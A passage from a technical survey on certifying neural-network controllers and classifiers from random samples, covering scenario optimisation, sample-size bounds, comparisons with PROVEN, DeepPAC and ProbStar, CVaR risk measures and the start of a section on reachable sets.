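With 1,000 samples and the same ε and δ, k can be as large as 61. About 50 of the samples will exceed the cap. The 62nd-lowest level is about 0.01 on average and is positive in roughly 95% of attempts. The engineers have to choose k before they look at the results; otherwise they could keep discarding samples until they got the result they wanted.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, connect this rule to conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks past errors to predict a range for the next one. They also show that, averaged over all possible batches, a new output falls below the reported level with probability at most (k + 1)/(N + 1), or 6.2% here. An individual batch can do worse than this average, so the condition with δ is stricter. A follow-up, *Bridging Conformal Prediction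 and Scenario Optimization* (2026), interprets the discarded samples as exceptions the engineers have agreed to allow.

Another option is to count successes instead of ranking levels. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) does this for a neural network that imitates a slower, optimisation-based controller. The paper samples random starting states and checks whether the network's error stays within a limit along each trajectory. It then estimates a bound on the probability of success using the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a tighter bound when nearly all the samples agree.

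Repeated testing raises the chance of a false certificate. If engineers retrain a controller after each failure and test it again on fresh samples, the chance of a false certificate over m rounds is at most mδ. Reusing the old samples is worse, because once the engineers have adjusted the controller to pass on those samples, the samples are no longer independent of it.

### Covering the outputs

The lowest sampled level tells an engineer how close the outputs come to the edge of the safe set, but not where they lie. The full method of Anderson and Sojoudi also finds a region that contains most of them. It relies on ε-covers, sets that contain the random output with probability at least 1 − ε. The lowest level on any ε-cover is a lower bound on r̄(ε), but a badly chosen cover makes this bound uselessly low. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore pick a family of shapes h(θ), described by p adjustable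 numbers θ, and look for the best member. A disc in the plane has p = 3, for its radius and the two coordinates of its centre. The ideal choice of θ would

maximise r̂(θ) − λv(θ) subject to P(f(X) ∈ h(θ)) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here r̂(θ) is the lowest level on h(θ), v(θ) grows with the size of the region, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much the engineer values a small region over a high level.

The constraint on the probability is the difficult part, since it is usually not convex even when every h(θ) is. Scenario optimisation replaces it with a requirement on samples. The engineer draws N independent inputs, computes the outputs y₁, …, y_N, and solves

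maximise r̂(θ) − λv(θ) subject to yⱼ ∈ h(θ) for every j.

For a single constraint aᵀy + b ≥ 0, the minimum of aᵀy + b over a ball with centre c and radius ρ is aᵀc + b − ρ‖a‖. This is affine in c and ρ, so a standard solver can handle the problem.

Anderson and Sojoudi prove that if the scenario problem is convex and has a solution θ*, and if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the region h(θ*) is an ε-cover. Its lowest level is then a valid lower bound on r̄(ε).

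They also give conditions that make the problem convex:

- Convex inequalities define the permitted values of θ, and v is convex.
- For each fixed output y, the statement "y lies in h(θ)" amounts to convex inequalities in θ.
- Every point of a blended region is a blend of points from the two original regions: h(tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂) ⊆ t·h(θ₁) + (1 − t)·h(θ₂) for t between 0 and 1.

The third condition makes r̂ concave. Every point in the blended region has the form ty₁ + (1 − t)y₂, with y₁ in one region and y₂ in the other, so its level is at least t·r̂(θ₁) + (1 − t)·r̂(θ₂). Balls satisfy the condition because blending two balls point by point gives exactly the ball with the blended centre and radius.

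### Why the count depends on p

The sample size comes from a theorem in Campi and colleagues' tutorial. In a convex scenario problem, at most p samples, called support constraints, change the solution when removed individually. The solution therefore depends on at most p samples, and it has passed a test on all the others.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, turned this idea into an exact formula. Let V be the probability that a new output falls outside the chosen region. Then

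P(V > ε) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵖ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i),

with equality when there are always exactly p support constraints.

To prove the equality, let F(α) be the probability that a region fitted to only p samples has at most probability α of missing a new output. A group of p samples determines the solution for all m samples if the other m − p fall inside its region. This happens with probability ∫(1 − α)^(m−p) dF(α). Exactly one of the C(m, p) groups determines the solution, so C(m, p) times the integral equals 1 for every m ≥ p. The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is F(α) = αᵖ, and integrating over α > ε gives the sum.

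Campi and Garatti's example is the smallest disc around 1,650 random points in the plane. With probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁵, the disc contains at least 99% of the distribution the points were drawn from. The simpler formula, with its factor of 2/ε, would require 2,903 points for the same guarantee.

The same theory applies when engineers use the samples to tune parameters, but every tuned parameter then counts towards p. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) first trains a controller and a safety certificate by ordinary means, then adjusts some of the certificate's parameters with a scenario program. The result may still violate the conditions on a small set of states, but the theorem limits the probability of that set.

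### Half-spaces as covers

If the engineer doesn't need a bounded region, the cover can be a half-space {y : cᵀy + d ≥ 0}. Unless c points in the same direction as a, the slack aᵀy + b has no lower limit on this half-space. The only useful choice is c = a/μ for some μ > 0. The half-space then consists of the points with aᵀy ≥ −μd, and its lowest level is b − μd. Writing r for this number, with λ = 0, reduces the scenario problem to

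maximise r subject to aᵀyⱼ + b ≥ r for every j.

The answer is the smallest sampled level, so the general method recovers the four-step one. Only one adjustable number remains, and Anderson and Sojoudi accordingly use p = 1. Campi and Garatti's sum then has a single term, (1 − ε)^N, which is the direct condition again. Their general formula is safe but asks for more than twice as many samples. The table shows both counts for δ = 10⁻⁵:

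| Tolerance ε | Samples by N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1) | Samples by (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 101 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 251 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 2,503 | 1,146 |
| 0.001 | 25,026 | 11,508 |

Anderson and Sojoudi also compare their method with Zakrzewski's from 2004, which assumes in advance that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It certifies a network if all of (1/ε)ln(1/δ) − 1 samples are safe, which is 115 samples for ε = 0.1. Anderson and Sojoudi object to this assumption and to the method's yes-or-no answer. The two methods certified the same share of inputs in every test, but the lowest sampled level also showed the margin by which each input passed. The direct condition also provides this margin, needs no assumption about the failure probability, and takes slightly fewer samples.

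### Several constraints at once

For a safe set with n constraints, Anderson and Sojoudi find a separate cover for each constraint, using ε/n and δ/n in place of ε and δ, and then intersect the covers. An output misses the intersection only if it misses at least one cover, which has probability at most n(ε/n) = ε. By the same argument, the chance of a false certificate is at most δ.

Each constraint then needs (2n/ε)(ln(n/δ) + p) samples. Anderson and Sojoudi draw a separate batch for each constraint, so the total grows like n² ln n. A grid operator with upper and lower limits on 30 quantities has n = 60 constraints. With half-space covers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each constraint needs 19,929 samples, or 1,195,740 in all. Anderson and Sojoudi warn that this much sampling may become impractical and suggest replacing the safe set with a simpler polyhedron inside it.

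However, a single batch of 19,929 samples would be enough for all 60 constraints, because adding up the failure probabilities gives a valid bound whether or not the failures are independent.

If the engineers only want the level, they don't need to split ε. The safety level s(f(X)) is a single random number, however many constraints it summarises, so the argument for the lowest sampled level applies to it. The engineers compute the smallest of the 60 slacks for each sampled output and report the lowest of these values across all samples. For ε = 0.1 this takes 110 samples instead of more than a million. The same method works for obstacles, where the level is a maximum of slacks.

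This shortcut also produces a cover, the set {y : aᵢᵀy + bᵢ ≥ r̂ for every i}. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains a random output with probability at least 1 − ε. It is the safe set with the limit on every slack moved from 0 to r̂. It may be far larger than the region where the outputs lie, so an engineer who wants a tight region still needs a family of shapes and the larger sample.

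### A controller for ten linked nodes

Anderson and Sojoudi tested the full method on a simulated system of ten linked nodes. Each node has one state and one control input, and the states change linearly from step to step. The controller is a graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes along the links. In each run, each of the controller's links is dropped with probability 0.2 to simulate communication failures. The starting state is the same in every run, so the random input is the pattern of surviving links.

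Each run lasted 20 steps, and the output was the final state of the first two nodes. The safe set required the first of these to be at least −0.05. With discs as covers, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 581 samples. They solved the scenario problem for three values of λ:

| Weight λ on a small disc | Certified level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0058 |
| 1 | 0.0054 |
| 100 | −0.0061 |

The first two results certify the controller and the third doesn't, although the controller is the same. A large disc has a nearly flat edge, which can rest against the lowest sample. A small disc curves more sharply, so it has to extend past that sample to contain the others, and here it extends outside the safe set. The negative level is therefore not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

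With λ = 0, the disc adds nothing to the certificate. If one sample is lower than all the rest, a disc whose lowest point is that sample will contain all the others once its radius is large enough. The lowest point of the best disc is therefore at the lowest sampled level, which a half-space would also have given. To certify that level alone, 225 samples would have been enough. With 581, the chance of a false certificate is about 10⁻¹³.

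A smaller example shows how much the choice of region can matter. A network applies ReLU to each of two inputs, which are uniformly distributed over the diamond |x₁ − 1| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The outputs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). The constraint is y₂ + 0.5 ≥ 0, so every output has a level of at least 0.5. But the smallest disc containing the triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1, so its lowest level is −0.5. With λ = 0.1, Anderson and Sojoudi's method produced a larger disc and certified the network. At this λ, the best level for a disc containing the whole triangle is about 0.13.

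They also repeated the ten-node experiment with a second constraint, which required the first node's state to be at most 0. This took 1,217 samples for each constraint. They could again certify the controller with λ = 0 and λ = 1 but not with λ = 100.

The experiment checks only two coordinates at the final step and constrains just one of them, so it leaves out most of what an operator would want to know. A state could fall far below −0.05 at step 10 and recover by step 20 without affecting the result, and the other nodes could end up anywhere. The check would be easy to extend. If the level of a run is the lowest slack over all ten nodes and all 20 steps, each run is still one sample and N stays the same. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes this kind of verification from whole trajectories.

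### Comparisons on classifiers

The other main experiments concern classifiers rather than controllers. They compare sampling with PROVEN, a method that Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, built on linear bounds. Let g(x) be the margin between the correct class and one other class. A verifier such as CROWN finds a linear function below it, wᵀx + k ≤ g(x), for every permitted x. Therefore

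P(g(X) > 0) ≥ P(wᵀX + k > 0).

The right-hand side involves only a weighted sum of the noise, and Weng and colleagues bound its probability with a formula when the noise is Gaussian or consists of independent bounded terms. PROVEN draws no samples, so its certificate has no failure probability δ. It also takes hardly more computation than the linear bounds alone. At a confidence level of 99.99%, Weng and colleagues certified noise up to 78.9% larger than worst-case analysis could on small networks, and up to 32.8% larger on large ones.

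This approach is weak because the linear bound must hold for every permitted input before any probability is calculated. In the throttle-and-brake example with the cap at 0.95, the two chords add to 1 for every x, so the linear bound on the slack is −0.05 everywhere. A calculation like PROVEN's would then certify a probability of zero, although 95% of the outputs are safe.

Anderson and Sojoudi used networks trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and added uniform noise to every pixel. For each network they took ten images, picked a rival class at random for each, and averaged the certified margins. This table shows the results for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, at ε = 0.001:

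| Largest noise per pixel | PROVEN | Lowest sampled margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 0.024 | 44.14 | 35.97 |
| 0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 0.1 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| 0.5 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 |

PROVEN's bound collapses as the noise grows, while the sampled margin falls slowly. For randomly generated linear classifiers, where a linear bound is exact, the two methods give nearly the same result. This supports Anderson and Sojoudi's explanation that the linear bounds cause the gap.

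The first two rows show that the two columns can't describe the same margins. Anderson and Sojoudi describe PROVEN's bound as tighter for small noise. If at most one margin in a thousand were below 68.87, at least 90% of batches of 101 samples would contain none that low, but in their own test with 101 samples, the lowest margin averaged 37.12. The two methods may have used different images or rival classes. That wouldn't explain the whole collapse at large noise, but it means the exact differences between the columns tell us little.

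In a companion paper, *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) used bisection to find the largest noise that each method could certify. On ReLU networks, sampling certified a radius between 620% and 4,300% larger than PROVEN's. They then tested more than 48,000 fresh inputs at the certified radius, and in every case the share of correct classifications exceeded 1 − ε. The search draws new samples at each step, so strictly speaking the failure probability is δ times the number of steps, though this makes little difference with δ = 10⁻⁵.

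They also compared sampling with DeepPAC, which uses samples to learn an affine approximation of the margin and then minimises that approximation over all permitted inputs. On a small classifier with two inputs and two outputs, both methods gave similar bounds for small noise. Sampling did better as the noise grew, and at a radius of 0.4 it could still certify the network on average, while DeepPAC could not.

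DeepPAC has to fit many more numbers. With n_x inputs and n_y outputs it needs

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + (n_x + 1)(n_y − 1) + 1).

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 311 samples for the small classifier, 731 for a network the size of an ACAS Xu network, and 141,551 for a digit classifier with 784 input pixels and ten classes. Using the lowest sampled margin requires 110 samples in all three cases, or 251 by Anderson and Sojoudi's formula.

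Worst-case bounds can reduce the time each sample takes without changing the number of samples. Anderson and Sojoudi keep the first few layers of a deep network and replace the rest with affine bounds, chosen so that the shortened network never has a higher safety level than the original. A certificate for the shortened network therefore also holds for the original. On random networks with up to 25 layers of 250 neurons, the most drastic shortening cut the sampling time by nearly a factor of 100 and lowered the certified level only slightly.

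### The case against worst-case analysis

Anderson and Sojoudi argue that worst-case analysis is unsuitable for random noise because the noise may have no upper limit and the worst inputs may be extremely unlikely. They cite an International Organization for Standardization guide, according to which absolute safety doesn't exist and designers should aim for tolerable risk.

Their best evidence comes from the two smallest digit classifiers, for which exact mixed-integer programming is feasible. The smallest change that causes a misclassification averages about 0.07 per pixel, but sampling certified random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel at ε = 0.001. The results differ because misclassified images exist within that range, but random noise rarely produces them. Loose bounds can't explain the gap, because mixed-integer programming found the exact minimum.

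The size of the gap probably depends heavily on the number of pixels. Suppose a margin depends equally on 784 inputs, each with independent uniform noise. In the worst case, all 784 changes move the margin in the same direction, and the total shift is 48 times the standard deviation of the shift under random noise. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the ratio is only 3.9. Random and worst-case certificates should therefore differ much less for a controller that uses a few sensor readings than for one that uses camera images.

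The argument also applies only if the noise is random, and Anderson and Sojoudi explicitly exclude adversaries. An attacker who can choose the input needs only one unsafe input, and 110 or even 25,026 random samples provide very little evidence about whether one exists.

### What the samples have to represent

The method doesn't need a formula for the input distribution, but engineers must be able to sample from the distribution of inputs the controller will receive in use. If the sampled distribution differs from the real one, and the probability of any event differs by at most η between them, the guaranteed bound on the chance of a violation rises from ε to ε + η. Anderson and Sojoudi extend their method to a finite list of possible distributions by sampling from each one. Wider uncertainty about the distribution requires other methods.

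Independence is just as important, and recorded data often lack it. A car that makes ten decisions a second produces 110 camera frames in 11 seconds, but they all show the same stretch of road in the same weather, so they amount to far fewer than 110 independent samples. Engineers also cannot save time by concentrating on difficult cases because, as Anderson and Sojoudi note, the theorem assumes that every sample comes from the same distribution.

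A controller also influences its own later inputs. If it steers slightly too far left, the next camera image comes from a position that a better controller would rarely reach. Samples collected while a human or an earlier version of the network was driving can therefore miss situations that the new controller encounters.

### Risk that accumulates

The tolerance ε applies to a single random input, but a controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. A certificate with ε = 0.001 per decision therefore allows an expected 36 violations an hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a violation is, which ε doesn't measure. A steering command slightly outside its range for a tenth of a second, for example, may be harmless.

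The expected number of violations is the same whether or not the decisions are independent, but the pattern can differ greatly. Independent violations would be scattered through the hour, and an hour without any would be practically impossible. If one situation causes them all, 36 may occur in a row, keeping the car outside its limits for 3.6 seconds, which is far more dangerous than 36 separate tenths of a second.

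To reduce the expected number of violations to one in 1,000 hours, the engineers need ε of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the direct condition requires about 414 million samples with no violations. This is feasible for a network on its own. Anderson and Sojoudi used a laptop to run 25,026 samples through the digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons in about two seconds. At that rate, 414 million samples would take about nine hours.

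Treating a whole drive as one sample may be better. Certifying that at most one drive in a thousand contains a violation requires 11,508 simulated drives without a violation. If each lasts an hour, that is again about 414 million decisions. The drives have to be independent, but the decisions within a drive can depend on one another, and the simulation includes the effect of each command on the next input. The simulated drives still have to resemble real ones closely. If some hazard occurs on one real drive in a hundred and the simulator leaves it out, the true chance of a violation could be ten times the certified limit, however many drives the engineers simulate.

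## Bounds on the probability and severity of violations

If every output in a large enough batch of random samples is safe, engineers can be confident that violations have probability at most ε. They don't know how far below ε the true probability lies or how severe any violations would be. The result applies only to the distribution they sampled.

### Adding up proved regions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a range that is certain to contain the probability of safety. They cut the input space into boxes and use CROWN's linear bounds to look for boxes where every output is safe and boxes where every output is unsafe. The rest stay undecided. The boxes overlap only along their faces, so their probabilities add. Let L be the total probability of the safe boxes, and let U be 1 minus the total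 probability of the unsafe ones. Then

L ≤ P(s(f(X)) ≥ 0) ≤ U,

and the gap U − L is the probability of the undecided boxes.

In the throttle and brake example with the cap at 0.95, the controller is safe when |x| ≤ 0.95. If every x between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the true probability of safety is 0.95. For positive x, the slack on the total is 0.95 − x, and linear bounds are exact there. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary gives cuts at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.96875. Positive values below 0.9375 are then safe and those above 0.96875 are unsafe. The negative half is a mirror image, so the probability of safety lies between 0.9375 and 0.96875. Two cuts on each side, at 0.94 and 0.96, would give the narrower range from 0.94 to 0.96.

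Li, Chen and colleagues use samples to find such cuts. They assume Gaussian noise and start with a box that holds nearly all the probability. Then they repeat four steps:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run sample inputs from this box through the network, and favour those whose outputs lie near the edge of the safe set.
3. Fit a regression tree to the samples. The tree splits the box along one input at a time, so that samples in the same part give similar results.
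4. Compute linear bounds on each part to see whether it is safe, unsafe or still undecided.

If the noise in each input is independent, the probability of a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ is

∏ᵢ [Φ((uᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ) − Φ((lᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The samples only determine where the cuts go, so an unlucky batch can make the range wider but not wrong.

Unlike the lowest sampled level, this range can also show that a controller fails a probabilistic requirement. If L ≥ 1 − ε, then r̄(ε) ≥ 0, and if U < 1 − ε, then r̄(ε) < 0. Replacing the safe set with {y : Ay + b ≥ t} gives a range for the probability that the level reaches t.

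The main test used nine ACAS Xu networks and the second requirement, which concerns the "clear of conflict" advisory. Li, Chen and colleagues call an output unsafe if this advisory has the lowest score, whereas the original requirement forbids the highest. In both versions it is the unsafe outputs that form a polyhedron. The table compares five of their results with those of ProbStar, a version of the star-set method that tracks probabilities:

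| Network | Li, Chen and colleagues | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,6 | 0.9847 to 1.0000 | 47 s | 0.9337 to 0.9972 | 316 s |
| 2,2 | 0.9241 to 0.9916 | 241 s | 0.8925 to 0.9804 | 430 s |
| 3,1 | 0.9233 to 0.9721 | 190 s | 0.9139 to 0.9695 | 274 s |
| 3,7 | 0.9236 to 0.9999 | 386 s | 0.9116 to 0.9977 | 465 s |
| 5,3 | 0.9734 to 1.0000 | 81 s | 0.9540 to 1.0000 | 145 s |

The new method gave the narrower range on all nine networks, but ProbStar had the lower upper bound on eight of them. Both ranges contain the true probability, so an engineer can combine the higher lower bound with the lower upper bound. For network 1,6, this gives a range of 0.9847 to 0.9972.

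These times compare a graphics processor with a CPU. Without parallel computing, the new method was 23 times as fast as ProbStar on network 1,6 and between 2 and 8 times as fast on the others. Li, Chen and colleagues tuned their settings on network 1,6, so the other eight are a fairer test. Halving the longest side of each box didn't finish within two hours on any of the nine.

The ranges are fairly wide because the experiments used a looser stopping rule than the theory. The program stopped once every undecided box had probability at most 10⁻⁵, however many remained. For network 2,2, the undecided boxes had a total probability of 0.0675, so there were at least 6,750 of them.

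More inputs make the problem harder. A simulated rocket lander has nine inputs, and its controller has to counter a sideways tilt with either the main engine or the side thrusters. Across four tests, the gap U − L ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, compared with 0.36 to 0.83 for ProbStar. Bounds that are 0.65 apart are of little use to an engineer.

Unlike ProbStar, the method also works for networks that don't use ReLU. On nine networks that imitate the ACAS Xu networks but use smooth tanh units, it finished in 1 to 22 minutes with gaps between 0.01 and 0.08. Halving the longest side instead finished only two of the nine within the 30-minute limit.

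### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem into branches by whether a neuron is on or off. In each branch, it replaces the network with linear bounds and computes the probability that a random input satisfies both the branch's conditions and the requirement. Adding these probabilities across branches gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of safety. In the throttle-and-brake example, splitting on both neurons separates positive from negative x, which makes the linear bounds exact. Each half contributes 0.475, for a total of exactly 0.95, compared with zero for PROVEN.

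Wang and Tsiotras compared their method, which splits on neurons, with the input-splitting method from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Each method had 120 seconds to decide whether the probability of safety was at least 0.95. On the ACAS Xu problems, which have five inputs, input splitting settled 92% of the problems and neuron splitting 48%. On image classifiers with 3,072 inputs, input splitting settled 7% and the better of two neuron-splitting versions settled 57%. The number of inputs isn't the only factor, because on the safety certificates for control tasks, which have at most five inputs, neuron splitting settled every problem and input splitting 92%.

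A branch is usually not a box, so its probability has no simple formula. Wang and Tsiotras estimate it by random sampling, so their answers have a small chance of error, below 10⁻⁴ for nearly all problems.

### Estimating the probability from samples

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolbox that relies only on samples. The toolbox runs random inputs through a network or a whole simulation and computes each output's distance from the edge of the safe set. For an output inside a polyhedron with normalised rows, this distance is the smallest slack. For an output outside the polyhedron, the toolbox finds the distance by solving a small optimisation problem.

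The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of the resulting estimates. For each level, compare the share of samples that fall below it with the true probability of falling below it. The chance that the two differ by more than γ at any level is at most 2e^(−2Nγ²), so the engineers need

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2γ²).

For γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 38,005 samples. In the throttle-and-brake example, about 95% of them would be safe, which gives a range of roughly 0.94 to 0.96. Well-placed boxes give the same range with certainty, whereas up to one batch of samples in a thousand may give a false range, but SAVER only has to run the network. Dividing γ by ten takes a hundred times as many samples.

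SAVER can also calculate how far the edge of the safe set would have to move to meet a required probability. It can find this distance from the estimated distribution or by the scenario method, which moves the edge until every sample lies inside.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried both options on a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a noisy camera image, and a simple formula turns these into a steering angle. The aircraft starts 5 metres off the centreline and should be within 1 metre of it after travelling 100 metres, with probability at least 0.9. After 381 runs, which took two hours, they concluded that the aircraft doesn't meet this requirement. The first option widened the limit to 1.9 metres and the second to 2.25 metres.

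Only the wider limit has the required guarantee. The first calculation used γ = 0.1, so if 90% of the samples meet a limit, the inequality guarantees only that at least 80% of all runs meet it.

### How bad the failures are

Suppose a second controller matches the throttle-and-brake network until |x| exceeds 0.95, and then also presses the other pedal fully. With the cap at 0.95, both controllers are safe with probability 0.95, so their pass rates are the same even though one exceeds the cap slightly and the other applies full throttle and full brake together. The original's violations have levels between 0 and −0.05, and the second controller's have levels between −1 and −1.05. The average levels differ only slightly. With the pedal limits included, the original's level is min(0.5, 0.95 − |x|), which averages 0.35, and the second controller's average is 0.05 lower.

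Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean loss in the worst ε share of cases. With −s(y) as the loss, it is

CVaR_ε = inf over β of { β + (1/ε)·E[max(0, −s(f(X)) − β)] }.

The infimum occurs at β = −r̄(ε), the loss that separates the worst ε share from the rest. The second term adds the average excess over that loss. At ε = 0.05, the CVaR is 0.025 for the original controller and 1.025 for the second, 41 times as large.

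The mean of the worst cases lies between the very worst case and the mildest of them, so

r* ≤ −CVaR_ε ≤ r̄(ε).

If CVaR_ε ≤ 0, the probability of a violation is at most ε. The converse fails, because a controller can keep this probability at or below ε and still have severe violations. Like the safety level, CVaR depends on the units of each constraint.

Pass rates and severity can even rank cases differently. Kishida, whose 2025 paper applies CVaR to neural networks, tested a digit classifier on random inputs from six distributions with the same mean and covariance:

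| Input distribution | Share classified correctly | Mean margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | 6.45 |
| Normal | 1.000 | 4.28 |
| Lognormal | 0.986 | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 0.985 | 3.83 |
| Power law | 0.973 | 3.94 |
| Student's t | 0.943 | −0.09 |

The power-law inputs caused nearly twice as many errors as the Weibull inputs, but the average margin in their worst fifth was slightly higher. The uniform and normal inputs caused no errors, but their worst margins differed by more than 2.

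Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply risk measures such as CVaR to whole runs of a controlled system, assigning each run the lowest level it reaches at any time. For a small racing car in a hallway and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, they use the estimated risk to choose between controllers. They also ask how much the risk can grow when a controller moves from a simulator to the real system.

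If each real run has a level at most Δ below that of its simulated counterpart, CVaR, a graded measure, rises by at most Δ. The probability of a violation can rise by much more. For example, if every simulated run has a level of 0.01 and negative levels are violations, a drop of 0.02 raises the failure rate from 0 to 100%.

CVaR is harder to certify from samples than a probability, because one event missing from the samples can have a loss large enough to change CVaR by any amount. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how large losses can be.

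### When the distribution is uncertain

Kishida assumes that the engineers know only the mean μ and covariance Σ of the input, and takes the highest CVaR over all distributions with those values. If the loss is an affine function of the input with mean m and standard deviation σ, this worst case is

m + σ√((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 0.05, the worst-case CVaR adds 4.36σ to the mean loss, compared with 2.06σ for a normal distribution. If a slack has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the worst-case CVaR of its loss is −0.5 + 0.436 = −0.064. Because this is negative, the violation probability is at most 5% whatever the shape of the distribution.

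For a neural network, Kishida uses the matrix inequality from the semidefinite method:

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0.

P describes the inputs, Q the ReLU units and S the requirement. Write w for the vector (x, 1) and z for the vector (x, f(x), 1). The ReLU term is never negative, so the inequality implies that in every run

zᵀSz ≤ −wᵀPw.

The loss at the output never exceeds a certain loss at the input. The original method required the input loss to be at most zero for every permitted input, while Kishida requires only that the input loss's worst-case CVaR be at most zero. Raising a loss can't lower its CVaR, so the worst-case CVaR of the output loss is also at most zero. The matrix inequality is unchanged, so checking it takes the same amount of work.

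Kishida tested this on a system with two states and a controller with three hidden neurons. The current state x has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, so ‖x‖² has mean 0.5. The average of ‖x‖² over the worst 10% of cases is therefore at most 0.5/0.1 = 5, whatever the distribution. For ε = 0.1, the input region is a disc of radius √5, and a semidefinite program finds a small ellipse for the next state.

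Some samples from the heavy-tailed t-distribution landed outside the ellipses, which is consistent with the guarantee because it allows up to a fraction ε of cases outside. The method is very conservative for distributions with lighter tails. Only about one in 22,000 normally distributed states lies outside the disc of radius √5. The experiment covers only one time step.

An older method based on confidence regions produced the same ellipses. *A Risk-Aware Control* (Kishida, 2023) gives a general reason. For a quadratic loss, the worst-case CVaR is at most zero if and only if the violation probability is at most ε for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. Bounding the probability over all these distributions therefore also bounds the severity. The paper treats each row of a polytope separately, so each constraint can fail with probability up to ε, and in different cases from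 the others.

The negative margin for the t-distribution in the classifier test is more troubling, because the certificate was meant to hold for every distribution with that mean and covariance. But the matrix inequality bounds a quadratic function of the score differences, and that function's average over the worst cases can differ from the margin's.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues fed a small network inputs from a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or covariance, and looked for a disc that contains the output with probability 0.999. From 3.8 million samples they estimated a radius of 767. The scenario method, which has to enclose all of its 12,510 samples, needed a radius of 16,221. Counting samples still works here, although Kishida's method doesn't apply and the mean loss in the worst cases could be infinite.

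Anderson and Sojoudi assume instead that the true distribution is one of q known distributions, such as those of camera noise in sun, rain and fog. For each distribution, they draw a separate batch of samples and solve a scenario problem with δ/q in place of δ. The union of the resulting covers is an ε-cover for all q distributions, and its level is the lowest of the q levels. With ten distributions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the lowest-sampled-level method needs 132 samples from each. The guarantee also holds for any mixture of the distributions, so engineers don't need to know how often each weather condition occurs.

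Anderson and Sojoudi's method works for any network and any safety level, whereas Kishida's requires knowing the network's weights and solving a large semidefinite program. But Anderson and Sojoudi's guarantee doesn't cover snow if snow isn't on the list of weather conditions. Kishida's covers any weather that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged, although real weather may well change both.

Another approach bounds the probability of a violation for every distribution close to the sampled one. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) builds sets that contain the system's states even when an adversary shifts the uncertain quantities by up to some radius. For distributions within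 a given Wasserstein distance of the sampled one, the bound on the chance of leaving these sets has an extra term that depends on that distance divided by the radius.

To see where this ratio comes from, suppose the sampled throttle and brake inputs lie between −0.9 and 0.9 and the cap is 0.95. Every level is then at least 0.05, and an input has to move by more than 0.05 to cause a violation. If the average movement is at most 0.001, at most 0.001/0.05 = 2% of the probability can move that far. With a cap of 0.91, the same controller would still pass every test on the sampled inputs, but its lowest level would be 0.01 and the bound would rise to 10%.

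## Proofs about the closed loop: reachable sets and invariant sets

A permitted steering command can let a car drift out of its lane. In some states the problem is worse, because no permitted command can keep the plant, the physical system that the controller steers, within its limits. Suppose the state x must stay between −1 and 1, the command must satisfy |u| ≤ 1, and the next state is

x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1u.

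At x = 1 the state is still within its limits, but every permitted command takes it out of bounds, since even the strongest correction, u = −1, gives x⁺ = 1.1.

The problem starts well before x = 1. From any x above 0.5, even u = −1 moves the state upwards, and its distance from 0.5 grows by at least 20% per step. From 0.6, the state can move to 0.62, which is still below 1, but it will pass 1 by the ninth step whatever the controller does. A safety proof therefore has to cover whole trajectories.

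### The safety level of a trajectory

The safety level of a trajectory is its lowest slack over all constraints and all times:

s(x₀, …, x_T) = minₜ minᵢ (aᵢᵀxₜ + bᵢ).

The worst case is the lowest such level over all permitted starting states and disturbances. The analyst can again consider each constraint separately, and now each time as well.

In an adaptive cruise control benchmark, for example, the car must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel behind the car ahead, so the slack is x_lead − x_ego − 1.4·v_ego − 10. The slack is at least 26.7 metres at the start, and then the lead car brakes. The trajectory's level is the lowest slack over the next five seconds.

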